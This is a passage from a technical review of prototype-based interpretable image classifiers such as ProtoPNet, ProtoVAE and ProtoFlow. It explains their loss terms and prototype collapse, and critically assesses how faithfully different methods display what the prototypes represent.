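The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, squared distances of 0, 1 and 9 give similarities of 9.21, 0.69 and 0.11. Similarity therefore changes sharply with distance among close matches, but hardly at all among distant patches.

A viewer can easily misread these scores. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype from its own species and 1.447 against a Brewer's sparrow prototype. The first score is less than three times the second, but with the same $\varepsilon$, the corresponding squared distances are about 0.02 and 0.31, which differ by a factor of 16.

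For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid. A final layer then computes a score for each species as a weighted sum of these 2,000 similarities.

Training has three stages. In the first, the encoder and the prototypes train together on the loss

$$\text{cross-entropy} + \lambda_1\,\text{Clst} + \lambda_2\,\text{Sep}$$

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of an image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same average computed with prototypes of other classes, so training increases that distance. In their 2025 overview of prototype formulations, Li and colleagues give ProtoPNet's weights as 0.8 for Clst and 0.08 for Sep.

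The cluster cost serves roughly the same purpose as $R_2$ but is easier to satisfy, because only one patch of each image has to lie near one prototype. The separation cost encourages prototypes that are characteristic of a species. A plain black eye, for example, makes a poor prototype if dozens of species have one, even though it may be easy for a person to name.

During this stage, the final layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. If a patch of a sparrow comes too close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow's score falls and the cross-entropy rises. The network can't compensate by changing these weights, so the encoder has to separate the two in latent space.

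The second stage, projection, replaces $R_1$ and moves each prototype onto a real training patch in one step.

Projection changes the classifier, so it could change its predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a little and the winning class is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per class, their bound requires the winning class to score at least 13.9 points above the runner-up, or odds of about a million to one after the softmax. The proof also assumes that the weights to other classes are 0 instead of −0.5. Measuring accuracy before and after projection is more useful, and Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) did this for a later network in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*. In five comparisons on birds and cars, projection raised or lowered its accuracy by at most 0.5 percentage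 points.

The third stage trains only the final layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and other classes from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues want to avoid explanations of the form "this is species A because it doesn't look like species B". The digit classifier relies heavily on such explanations.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was less accurate than the corresponding ordinary network in four of six comparisons, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and more accurate in the other two. Chen and colleagues also found that a prototype usually shows background when its nearest training patches come from more than one class. The network can prune these prototypes automatically.

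### ProtoVAE: a Gaussian around each prototype

Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022) brought back the decoder and whole-image prototypes in *ProtoVAE*. They argue that restricting prototypes to real training patches limits a network, because the training set may contain few patches that represent a class well.

ProtoVAE is built on a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder maps each image to a small region of latent space instead of a single point. It does this by outputting the mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$ of a Gaussian for every latent coordinate. During training, the network samples a vector from these Gaussians, decodes it, and compares the vector with the prototypes using ProtoPNet's similarity function. The decoder is therefore trained on many slightly different vectors for each image, which makes it more likely to produce a sensible image from a prototype that doesn't match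 the encoding of any image. On MNIST each digit has five prototypes, and a final layer turns the 50 similarities into class scores.

The loss adds a VAE term and an orthonormality term to the cross-entropy. For an image $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the VAE term is

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu,\sigma)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(\phi_j,I)\big)$$

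The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is the KL term, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It compares the image's Gaussian with a Gaussian of width 1 centered at each of the $M$ prototypes $\phi_j$ of the image's class. When the image's widths are also 1, the divergence is half the squared distance between $\mu$ and the prototype.

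The weight $w_j$ is the image's similarity to prototype $j$ divided by the sum of its similarities to all the prototypes of its class. For example, if a class had two prototypes at squared distances of 1 and 9 from the image, the similarities would be 0.69 and 0.11, so the weights would be 0.87 and 0.13. Training would therefore pull the image mainly towards the nearer prototype.

The KL term matters to a viewer because it keeps the prototypes near encoded images, where the decoder was trained, and ties each prototype to its nominal class. No other term ties prototypes to classes, and the final layer has no information about which prototypes belong to which digit. Without the KL term, the five prototypes labelled "2" could lie far from any encoded image of a 2.

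As a side effect, ProtoVAE's KL term tends to draw all the prototypes of a class towards the middle of the class. The weights in this term never reach zero, so every image of a class pulls at least slightly on every prototype of that class. In the two earlier networks, the distance terms pull each image only towards its nearest prototype.

The orthonormality term counteracts this. For each class, the network subtracts the average of the prototypes from each one and puts the results in the columns of a matrix $\bar{\Phi}$. The penalty is

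$$\lVert \bar{\Phi}^{T}\bar{\Phi} - I \rVert_F^2$$

which is the sum of the squared entries of the matrix inside the bars. It grows when the centred prototypes point in similar directions or have lengths other than 1. If all five prototypes of a digit coincide, the centred vectors are all zero and the penalty is 5. It can't reach 0, because centred vectors always add up to zero and so can't all be perpendicular. Its minimum is 1, when all five prototypes are equally far apart, at a distance of about 1.41.

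This spacing is the same for every class, however much the images in a class vary. Gautam and colleagues name the fixed number of prototypes as ProtoVAE's main limitation, noting that there are more ways to write a 4 than a 1. The term keeps the five prototypes for the digit 1 apart in latent space even if 1s don't come in five visibly different forms.

### How prototypes collapse

Prototype collapse is easiest to recognise when the displayed pictures repeat. When Gautam and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on QuickDraw, two training images represented all ten prototypes for the class "lion", with five prototypes each, and one of the two was an uninformative drawing. In a model with a decoder, collapse shows up as several nearly identical decoded pictures, as happened when Li and colleagues trained their model on car images without $R_2$.

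ProtoPNet's loss does little to prevent prototypes of the same class from converging on the same spot. The cluster cost counts only the best match, so ten prototypes on one spot satisfy it as well as a single prototype does. The separation cost applies only to prototypes of other classes, and no term measures the distance between two prototypes of the same class.

Once two prototypes coincide, they tend to stay together. *DDCL* (2026), a paper on deep clustering, proves that for one common type of loss, the gradients of two coinciding prototypes point in the same direction, so the loss does not push them apart. *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025) finds the same problem in self-supervised learning, where networks train without labels. It attributes the problem to training the encoder and prototypes jointly, which produced redundant prototypes early on. Updating the two separately kept the prototypes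 more varied.

The argument also applies to the first stage of ProtoPNet's training, in which all the prototypes of a class have the same fixed weights, so the cross-entropy moves two coinciding prototypes identically. Projection can turn close prototypes into exact duplicates by moving them to the same patch. If the engineer then repeats the training cycle, as Chen and colleagues allow, the next round starts with those duplicates.

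*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to cross-entropy. Late in training, cross-entropy tends to pull all the latent vectors of a class towards their average, an effect called neural collapse. If every patch of a bird had the same vector, all the prototypes of its species would end up at that vector too. The paper calls this result "a geometric inevitability" and argues that penalties for similar prototypes can't reliably prevent it, because cross-entropy can overpower them.

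That explanation probably doesn't cover every case. On MNIST, k-means found more varied prototypes in ProtoPNet's own latent space than training did, so the space evidently still contained different kinds of each digit, and the trained prototypes had not spread out over them.

Researchers can sometimes repair a network after training. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) describes Proto-RSet, which removes unwanted prototypes from a trained ProtoPNet. In a skin cancer classifier with 21 prototypes, the researchers wanted to remove ten but couldn't do so without losing accuracy. They generated 25 more, found that nine of these mainly showed background, and removed those nine along with the original ten. With the remaining 27 prototypes, the classifier matched its original accuracy. The method depends on someone looking through the prototypes and recognising the bad ones.

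### When accuracy hides the problem

Gautam and colleagues retrained ProtoVAE on MNIST without the orthonormality term, without the KL term, and without either. The table shows the average accuracy and its standard deviation over four runs.

| Loss | Test accuracy (%) | Decoded prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 99.4 ± 0.1 | Different forms of each digit |
| Without orthonormality | 99.2 ± 0.1 | Collapsed to the centre of each class |
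| Without the KL term | 58.8 ± 10.7 | Unreliable |
| Without both | 98.9 ± 0.1 | Not shown |

Without the orthonormality term, the network's accuracy on the 10,000 test images drops from about 99.4 to 99.2 percent, which matches an ordinary classifier with the same encoder. An engineer who checked only the accuracy would have no reason to suspect that the five prototypes for each digit had become copies of one another. This is especially easy to miss on MNIST, because one good prototype per digit is enough to classify nearly every image.

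Removing the KL term has a much more visible effect. Accuracy falls by about 40 points and varies widely between runs. Strangely, removing the orthonormality term as well brings accuracy back to 98.9 percent, which Gautam and colleagues don't explain. One possible explanation, which would need testing, is that the orthonormality term keeps the prototypes of a class about 1.41 apart, while the encoder, without the KL term, can place images far from all of them. At such distances the similarity function is almost flat, which gives the classifier little information for separating the classes. With both terms removed, the prototypes can spread out to match the images.

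The version without either term should worry an engineer most, because it classifies well even though nothing in its loss keeps the prototypes near their own class, near real images or apart from each other. A classifier can be accurate even when its prototypes have lost their meaning, so someone has to decode the prototypes and look at them.

### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes for every class, even when several classes share a feature. ProtoPool, by Rymarczyk and colleagues, keeps one pool of prototypes for all classes. It uses 202 for the 200 bird species in CUB, about a tenth of ProtoPNet's 2,000.

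In ProtoPool, each class has up to ten slots, and each slot starts with an equal probability of about 0.005 for every prototype in the pool. The network learns which prototype to assign to each slot by ordinary gradient descent, using the Gumbel-Softmax, which adds random noise to the slot's values before applying a softmax. A temperature parameter controls how evenly the probability is spread, and at low temperatures nearly all of it goes to one prototype. By the end of training, each slot is effectively assigned a single prototype.

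A further term penalises overlap between the slots of a class, so that the same prototype doesn't fill two of them. Without it, accuracy on CUB fell from 85.5 to 82.4 percent. But the term compares the slots' probabilities, not the prototypes' positions in latent space, so two different prototypes in the pool could still be near-duplicates.

When classes share a prototype, a viewer should read it differently. Two yellow warbler species can share a prototype for yellow feathers, and nine car models share one of a curved tailgate. Such features are often easier to name than the fine marks that separate species, but a shared prototype alone can't explain why the network chose one of those classes over another. Projection also searches the patches of every class that uses the prototype, so the displayed feathers may come from a different species than the one the network predicted.

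ProtoPNet scores a prototype by its highest similarity in the grid. ProtoPool instead uses focal similarity, which subtracts the average similarity from the highest to discourage prototypes that match the background. A prototype that scores 5 in all 49 cells, as a patch of plain sky might, gets a focal similarity of 0, while one that scores 5 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere gets 4.9.

On CUB, focal similarity barely changed accuracy, which was 85.5 percent with it and 85.3 percent without it. But when 40 crowdworkers rated the salience of the highlighted features from 1 to 5, the average was 3.66 with focal similarity and 2.85 without it. As with ProtoVAE on MNIST, accuracy did not reflect a difference that people could see. However, these ratings measured how much a feature stood out, and a patch can stand out even if no one knows what it represents.

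### Giving prototypes a width

ProtoVAE puts a Gaussian of width 1 around each prototype, but its classifier compares images only with the Gaussians' centres. Other networks, such as ProtoFlow, learn the width as well and use the Gaussian's density as the similarity score. ProtoFlow's encoder can also run in reverse.

A learned width makes it harder to compare scores between prototypes. In one dimension, a Gaussian of width 1 has a density of 0.40 at its centre, and a Gaussian of width 3 has 0.13. An exact match with the wide prototype therefore scores lower than an exact match with the narrow one. Three units from the centre, the order reverses, with densities of 0.004 for the narrow prototype and 0.08 for the wide one. A viewer who sees only the central image and the score can't tell whether a low score means a poor match or a wide prototype.

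In the 2025 overview, Li and colleagues compared several types of prototype within ProtoPNet's architecture. On CUB, with a DenseNet-121 encoder, ProtoPNet's Euclidean prototypes scored 33.6 percent, Gaussian prototypes 45.9, cosine prototypes 68.7 and their own HyperPG prototypes 70.7. The ranking may be right, but the Euclidean score is suspiciously low. Chen and colleagues got 80.2 percent from ProtoPNet with the same encoder on cropped photographs. On car photographs, Euclidean prototypes scored 36.2 percent in the overview, while Rymarczyk and colleagues list ProtoPNet at 86.1 percent with a smaller encoder. Differences in training probably account for much of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that Euclidean prototypes are inherently worse.

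### Fixing the geometry in advance

The overview lists 14 related networks, eight of which still use Euclidean prototypes. More recent work has focused on simplifying training and preventing collapse. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compares eight earlier part-prototype networks, including ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. Seven of them train in several stages, and seven need extra loss terms, whose weights engineers must tune for each dataset.

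Jia and colleagues replace ProtoVAE's penalty with a strict rule in their network, AMP. The prototypes of a class must be perpendicular to each other and have length 1 after every training step, so they can't converge on one point. The score for a class depends on how much of a patch's vector lies in the space that the class's prototypes span.

Perpendicular prototypes may still mean nothing to a person. Suppose a patch has the vector (3, 4) and the class has two prototypes, one along each axis. They contribute 9 and 16 to the classifier's score, so both appear to matter. If both prototypes are rotated by 45 degrees, they remain perpendicular and the classifier's score is still 25, but the contributions become 24.5 and 0.5, so only one prototype seems to matter. AMP learns a weight for each prototype, which removes some of this ambiguity. It also adds two loss terms, one that encourages each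 prototype to respond to a small area and one that encourages different prototypes to respond to different areas.

OPAL fixes the prototypes and trains only the encoder, in a single stage with cross-entropy as the only loss. Each class gets its own block of latent coordinates, and each prototype is one of the axes. At every position in the image grid, all the prototypes compete through a softmax. The network then keeps each prototype's highest value and the position where it occurred. Carretero and colleagues report that OPAL is more accurate than the corresponding ordinary networks on detailed photographs of birds, cars, pets and flowers.

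OPAL's prototypes can't collapse onto one another, but they could still respond to the same part of an image. If a class has two prototypes and each reaches 1 in a different cell, the network rescales (1, 1) to length 1 and gets (0.71, 0.71), a perfect match for the class. If both reach 0.5 in the same cell, rescaling (0.5, 0.5) gives the same result. The loss is the same in both cases, so an engineer has to check whether the trained network's prototypes pick out different parts. Since an axis has no training patch of its own, a viewer can learn what it stands for only by comparing the regions it selects across many images.

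## Showing a latent prototype as an image

Classifiers store every latent prototype as a list of numbers, which people need to see as a picture. OPAL's axes are an extreme case of this difficulty. An engineer can show a training image with a similar vector, pass the vector through a decoder, run an invertible encoder backwards, or use a generative model to synthesise images that produce a strong response. The choice of method can affect whether the same prototype looks convincing or meaningless.

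### Training images as stand-ins

The simplest way to show a prototype is to display the nearest training image, which is as sharp as the dataset allows. Without projection, however, this image is only a substitute for the prototype. *ProtoSolo* (2025) skips projection because it changes the network abruptly, which can reduce accuracy, and shows the closest training match for each prototype instead.

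Even when the displayed image has exactly the same vector as the prototype, the image contains information that the vector lacks. An encoder that turns 784 pixels into 40 numbers usually discards some detail, so different images can have the same vector. For example, if an encoder records only the shape and slant of a digit, a thin 4 and a thick 4 that match in both get the same vector. If the display shows the thick one, a viewer may conclude that thickness matters, although the classifier has no information about it.

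A photograph also doesn't show which of its features matter. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a blue jay prototype, which could stand for the bird's colour, shape or feather texture.

As Ma and colleagues argue, showing several images narrows down what a prototype represents. If the images include both thin and thick 4s, the prototype probably doesn't represent thickness. *Part-Set Prototypes for Explainable Mountain Gazelles Sex Classification* (2026) retrieves the training images that activate each prototype most strongly and marks where each one matches. However, many real inputs match a prototype less closely than these top-ranked images do. Some images from the middle of the ranking are also worth including, since they might show that a prototype that seemed to stand for horns also responds to branches.

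### Decoders

A decoder's only input is the vector, so it can't recover details the vector leaves out, such as how thick a particular 4 was. Most decoders are trained to minimise the squared difference between each image and its reconstruction, which leads them to fill in missing details with averages. Suppose half of the images with a given vector have a value of 0 at some pixel and the other half have a value of 1. Drawing either value gives an average squared error of 0.5, while drawing 0.5 gives 0.25, so the decoder learns to draw grey.

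A decoded prototype can be blurred because the encoder discarded a detail or because the decoder was too weak to reproduce it. When ProtoVAE's CIFAR-10 prototypes come out blurred, a reader can't tell from the pictures which happened.

A sharp picture can also mislead, because a powerful decoder can fill in details that are typical of the training images but absent from the vector. The decoder's output also becomes unreliable for prototypes far from any encoded image, which is why Li and colleagues needed $R_1$ in their digit classifier. One check is to encode the decoded picture and measure how far the new vector lies from the prototype. If the distance is large, the classifier would score the picture as a poor match for the prototype it is meant to show.

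### ProtoFlow: running the encoder backwards

Carmichael and colleagues introduce ProtoFlow, a network whose encoder is a normalizing flow. Each step of a normalizing flow has an exact inverse, so ProtoFlow doesn't need a separate decoder.

One common kind of step splits its input into two parts and changes the second by an amount that depends on the first. If the input is (2, 3) and the rule is to add the square of the first number to the second, the output is (2, 7). The first number is unchanged, so the network can undo the step by squaring 2 again and subtracting the result from 7. The function that computes the amount doesn't have to be reversible, so it can be a complicated neural network.

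Because a flow can't discard any information, its latent vector must have at least as many numbers as the image. For CIFAR-10, this is at least 3,072, compared with 512 in KMEx's ResNet34. ProtoFlow's encoder, DenseFlow, also adds random numbers to the vector during encoding, so encoding an image twice gives slightly different results. Carmichael and colleagues reduce this variation at test time by averaging over 100 passes. Displaying a prototype only requires converting a latent vector to an image, and that conversion is exact.

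A flow also gives every image $x$ a probability density, which it computes from the density of the latent vector $f(x)$:

$$p(x) = p_Z(f(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The determinant corrects for stretching. In one dimension, if $f$ doubles every distance, the data are half as dense in latent space, so the formula multiplies the latent density by two.

Each class in ProtoFlow has a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, and each Gaussian is a prototype with its own mean $\mu_{c,k}$, covariance $\Sigma_{c,k}$ and weight $w_{c,k}$. The probability of class $c$ is that class's share of the total density:

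$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\sum_k w_{c,k}\,\mathcal{N}(f(x);\mu_{c,k},\Sigma_{c,k})}{\sum_{c'}\sum_k w_{c',k}\,\mathcal{N}(f(x);\mu_{c',k},\Sigma_{c',k})}$$

If an image has a density of 0.03 under the bird mixture, 0.01 under the airplane mixture, and zero under the mixtures for the other classes, the network gives "bird" a probability of 75 percent. The determinant cancels because it is the same for every class.

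The training objective combines cross-entropy with a diversity term that rewards distance between the Gaussians of a class. The diversity term uses a modified Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The ordinary version is of little use in so many dimensions. For two Gaussians of width 1 whose means differ by 1 in each of 3,072 coordinates, the squared distance is $1-e^{-384}$, so close to 1 that moving the means has no measurable effect. The modified version divides the exponent by the number of dimensions, which gives 0.12, a value that training can still increase.

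On CIFAR-10, ProtoFlow classifies 91.54 percent of test images correctly, compared with 85.3 percent for KMEx. The two results aren't directly comparable because ProtoFlow started from a different pretrained network and averaged its predictions over five altered copies of each test image. ProtoFlow does much worse on detailed photographs. On cropped CUB bird images it scored 50.58 percent, while a ProtoPNet that Carmichael and colleagues trained themselves scored 76.42 percent. Resolution probably explains some of the gap, since the available DenseFlow models accept at most 64×64 pixels and ProtoPNet used 224×224.

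### When the mean and the samples disagree

An engineer can show a ProtoFlow prototype as an image by mapping the mean of its Gaussian back to an image, or by doing the same with random samples from the Gaussian. On CIFAR-10, the two methods gave opposite impressions of the same prototypes.

The difference came from consistency regularisation, an optional loss term. During training, the network receives two altered copies of each image, for example with small rotations or shifts. The term penalises the network when one copy has a low density under the class predicted for the other. Carmichael and colleagues trained one model with this term and one without it, with the other settings unchanged.

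| Training on CIFAR-10 | Inverted means | Inverted random samples |
|---|---|---|
| With consistency regularisation | Fairly recognisable images | Noise |
| Without it | Blurry and uninformative | Good images that fit the class |

A viewer would prefer the first model if shown only the means, but the second if shown only the samples. A poor decoder can't explain this difference, because every image in both displays is an exact inversion.

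In one dimension, many samples from a Gaussian fall close to the mean, but in 3,072 dimensions almost none do. If the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, a sample differs slightly from the mean in every coordinate, and the differences add up to a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55. Nearly all samples lie between 52 and 59 from the mean, even though the mean has the highest density of any point. Inverting the mean therefore shows the vector that would match the prototype best, while inverting samples shows what the rest of its distribution contains.

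Carmichael and colleagues first suspected that consistency regularisation had changed the widths of the Gaussians, but found no significant difference. They then measured the distance from each encoded image to its nearest mean, which was significantly smaller in the model without the regularisation. They think this helps explain why that model's samples look more realistic. It can only be part of the explanation, because realistic samples require real images to lie in the same places as the samples, and distance to the mean does not measure direction.

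They conclude that the noisy samples come from regions that are uninformative to a person about the task, and that showing only the recognisable means would have hidden this. The experiment supports the claim about the means well. The noisy samples don't imply that the classifier is wrong about real images, since a Gaussian can classify those correctly and still cover a lot of space that no image occupies. The researchers also judged the image quality themselves.

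Truncation, which means drawing samples only from within a chosen radius of the mean, can make the samples look better. A smaller radius gives cleaner but less varied images. The radius at which noise appeared depended on the dataset, the training and the individual prototype. Shrinking the radius until the images look good will therefore hide the problem that the samples could reveal. Carmichael and colleagues suggest fixing the radius in advance and using the samples to judge whether the neighbourhood within it is informative.

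A high density from an invertible network such as ProtoFlow also does not guarantee that the input resembles the prototype. In one test on CIFAR-10, an image of uniformly random pixels had a high density under ProtoFlow's prototypes, and the density fell quickly as the researchers restored real pixels in random order.

### Removing prototypes from ProtoFlow

Showing samples for every prototype can produce too many images to study. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so ten prototypes per class and eight samples per prototype would require 800 images. Carmichael and colleagues therefore removed the prototypes with the lowest mixture weights. They chose the cut-off using Otsu's method, which makes the weights on each side as uniform as possible.

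Most of the removed prototypes had added almost nothing to classification. On CIFAR-10, removing 78 percent of the prototypes lowered accuracy from 91.54 to 91.13 percent, which is 41 more errors in 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, removing 89.9 percent lowered accuracy from 69.80 to 69.63 percent.

The result was different on MNIST, where removing 54 percent of the prototypes lowered accuracy from 99.39 to 96.26 percent and raised the number of errors from 61 to 374. The model also became much worse at encoding the images, needing 1.13 bits per pixel instead of 0.535, while on CIFAR-10 this figure didn't change. Some of the discarded MNIST prototypes were evidently important despite their low weights.

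Weights are an unreliable guide, probably because they have little effect in the formula for the class probability. In thousands of dimensions, one Gaussian can easily give an image a density billions of times higher than another does, so a weight several times smaller rarely changes which prototype fits best. A more direct test is to count the images for which each prototype is the best match, as the ghosting measure does. Carmichael and colleagues computed a related score, which is 1 if images are spread evenly over all the prototypes and 0 if a single prototype is the best match for every image. The score was between 0.50 and 0.67 on three datasets. With 100 prototypes, it would be 0.5 if only ten were used, all equally.

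### How ProtoPNet marks a patch

Part prototypes need a further step, because the display has to show which part of the image the prototype matched. ProtoPNet enlarges the 7×7 map of similarities between a prototype and the grid cells to 224×224 pixels by bicubic interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the original 49. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains the highest 5 percent of the values, which cover about 2,500 pixels, or roughly two and a half grid cells. ProtoPNet uses the same procedure to mark the patch in a new image and to crop the prototype from its training image.

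The procedure assumes that a cell in the upper right of the grid describes the upper right of the image. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) point out that nothing in the method guarantees this. Swapping the grid's rows and columns would leave every prediction the same, because ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity wherever it occurs, but it would move a rectangle from the upper right of the image to the lower left.

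A cell can also depend on far more of the image than its own 32×32 pixels. Its receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect its value, and this set grows with each convolutional layer. In most encoders used for part prototypes, the average receptive field is the whole image. The smallest, in VGG19, covers about 70 percent of it. The rectangle therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have contributed to the match.

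The rectangle can add to the confusion. If two distant cells have nearly equal similarities, it has to enclose them and everything in between. Interpolation also makes 49 numbers look like a detailed map of 50,176 pixels, which may lead viewers to think the network scored every pixel.

Later networks have mostly kept this display. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) notes that ProtoPool and PIP-Net use the same simple enlargement. The paper instead traces the similarity score back through the encoder.

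### Testing whether the marked pixels matter

A receptive field covers all the pixels that could affect a cell, but many of them may have little influence in practice. In *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) measured this influence directly for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree sends an image down a decision tree according to which prototypes the image contains.

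The enlarged similarity map was compared with two alternatives, SmoothGrads and prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), with random maps as a baseline. SmoothGrads calculates how sensitive the similarity is to each pixel and averages the result over several noisy copies of the image. PRP applies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a prototype's similarity score instead of a class score.

In the first test, the researchers blacked out the pixels that each method ranked highest, in steps of 0.1 percent up to 2 percent of the image. After each step, they measured how much of the original similarity remained. The table shows the average fraction that remained for the prototypes' own training images, with ResNet50 encoders. A lower number means the method found pixels that mattered more.

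| Network and images | Enlarged map | SmoothGrads | PRP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped birds | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| ProtoPNet, cars | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| ProtoTree, cars | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.99 |

The enlarged map was hardly better than random for ProtoTree, but only slightly worse than the alternatives for ProtoPNet on birds. Cropping probably helped, because a misplaced rectangle is still likely to land on the bird when the bird fills the picture. ProtoPNet's patches were less accurate on new images, where the enlarged map scored 0.71 for birds and 0.88 for cars.

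In the random column, blacking out randomly chosen pixels removed up to 40 percent of ProtoPNet's similarity, so some of the drop in every column comes from damaging the image. Xu-Darme and colleagues limited the deletions to 2 percent to reduce this effect.

The second test used the bird outlines supplied with CUB. The researchers counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5 percent of it overlapped with the bird. With the enlarged map, 35.4 percent of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9 percent of its patches in test images appeared irrelevant. With PRP, both figures fell to 0.5 percent. The network was the same in both cases, so most of its apparent reliance on branches and sky came from the method used to display the patches.

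The correction was much smaller for ProtoPNet. The share of irrelevant prototypes fell from 2.1 to 1.4 percent with a ResNet50 encoder and from 15.4 to 10.0 percent with VGG19. Some of ProtoPNet's prototypes may therefore really depend on background. PRP's result for ProtoTree isn't conclusive either. In the first test, the pixels that PRP ranked highest accounted for only part of ProtoTree's similarity, and eliminating most of it required removing about 7 percent of the image. A patch made from the top 2 percent can lie on the bird even when the network also uses some of the surroundings.

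These results matter when people delete prototypes that seem to show background. If the display is wrong, they could remove a prototype that responds to a wing and keep one that responds to the sky.

### Changing the pixels outside the rectangle

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) took the most similar prototype for each CUB test image and drew a rectangle around the top 10 percent of its enlarged map. They then searched for small changes to the pixels outside the rectangle that would lower the similarity as much as possible. If the match depended only on the marked patch, no change outside it would lower the similarity.

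For ProtoPNet, the similarity fell by 23.7 percent on average, and the network's accuracy fell from 76.4 to 68.2 percent. The rectangle often moved as well, even though nothing inside the original one had changed. Because the search looks for the worst case, the figures don't measure how much the surroundings matter in an ordinary photograph. They do show that the marked patch alone doesn't explain the score, although a reader would naturally take the display to mean that it does.

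Sacha and colleagues reduced the problem by covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise, which adds little computation and discourages the network from relying on distant context. The drop in similarity shrank to 5.0 percent, and accuracy on unmodified images rose to 78.6 percent. Adding a loss term that compares each image with a copy showing only the marked region reduced the drop to as little as 1.7 percent, with accuracy at 76.5 percent. This term lengthens training by about 40 percent.

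PixPNet, the network in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, restricts the receptive field instead. Each cell in its encoder's grid depends on a limited region of the image, and PixPNet marks exactly that region. This restriction reduces accuracy somewhat. On uncropped bird images, accuracy was 75.3 percent with an average receptive field of 9.7 percent of the image, and 80.1 percent with an average of 70.4 percent. The network with the larger receptive field still marks the correct pixels, but its regions can hardly count as parts because they cover most of the photograph.

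To test the marked regions, Carmichael and colleagues started with random pixels and restored the real ones in the order of each method's ranking. With a ResNet18 encoder, they had to restore 4.1 percent of the pixels to recover the original similarity using PixPNet's map, 25.4 percent using PRP and 96.8 percent using the enlarged map. With ResNet50, the figures were 72.8, 100 and 97.8 percent, so PRP did no better than simple enlargement. This conflicts with PRP's advantage in the blackout tests, which also used a ResNet50 encoder, although the networks and the way of removing pixels differed. PRP is a reasonable second check, but an engineer should test it on the network in question before relying on it.

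### Synthesising prototypes without the training data

Training images may be unavailable, for instance because they are confidential medical scans. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) uses the text-to-image generator FLUX.1-schnell to produce prototypes for an already trained classifier without using any real images.

A classifier's features usually overlap, so one visual property affects many channels. ProDG rotates the feature space to separate them. It measures success by purity, which is a channel's activation divided by the length of the whole feature vector at the same position. If the vector is (1, 1), the first channel has a purity of 0.71. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the vector into (1.41, 0) and raises the purity to 1.

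For each channel, ProDG begins with the class name whose generated images give the highest purity. It then alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting the numerical form of the text prompt, with the prompt changes chosen to make the generated images activate the channel more purely. Two penalties keep the prompts near their starting points and discourage repetitive images. To explain a prediction, ProDG generates images for the channels that contributed most to the predicted class.

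The classifier's accuracy doesn't change, because its final layer can undo any rotation exactly. This guarantees only that the predictions stay the same, although Borycki and colleagues present it as a guarantee of faithfulness. Since every rotation preserves the predictions, unchanged accuracy isn't evidence that ProDG's particular channels are the right way to divide up what the classifier computes. The ranking of channels also treats negative activations as zero, although the rotated classifier uses them. A channel with an activation of −2 and a weight of −1.5 adds 3 to the class score but gets no importance in the explanation.

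The generator's training also affects the pictures. A prompt that starts from "tortoise" tends to produce convincing tortoises even if the classifier responds only to the shell. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail on concepts the generator hasn't learned, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. For confidential scans, someone would have to train such a generator on similar scans, so the confidentiality problem would arise there instead.

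In the ProDG user study, participants saw an input image with two sets of ProDG prototypes and chose the set that matched it better. One set started from the class names that activated the network most strongly, and the other from random class names. On ImageNet, participants chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The corresponding figures were 57 percent for EPIC, which finds prototypes for a trained classifier in real images, and 59 percent for InfoDisent, which separates a network's features and shows crops of real images. Accuracy was lower on the bird photographs, whose classes look much more alike.

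The 73 percent result shows that people could connect the pictures with the input. It is weaker evidence that they learned anything about the classifier, because a set of pictures that began with relevant class names is likely to contain the right kind of object. A viewer can match one tortoise to another without knowing which feature the network used. The study included only three images from each dataset, and the paper doesn't give the number of participants.

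Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG had an average rank of 1.85, InfoDisent 1.95 and EPIC 2.20, where 1 is best and random rankings would average 2. Borycki and colleagues report significant differences between ProDG and InfoDisent and between InfoDisent and EPIC, but not between ProDG and EPIC. This combination can't be right, because the test applies the same threshold to every pair and ProDG and EPIC have the largest difference in average rank. Until someone corrects the analysis, the ranks show at most a slight preference for ProDG.

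### Choosing a display

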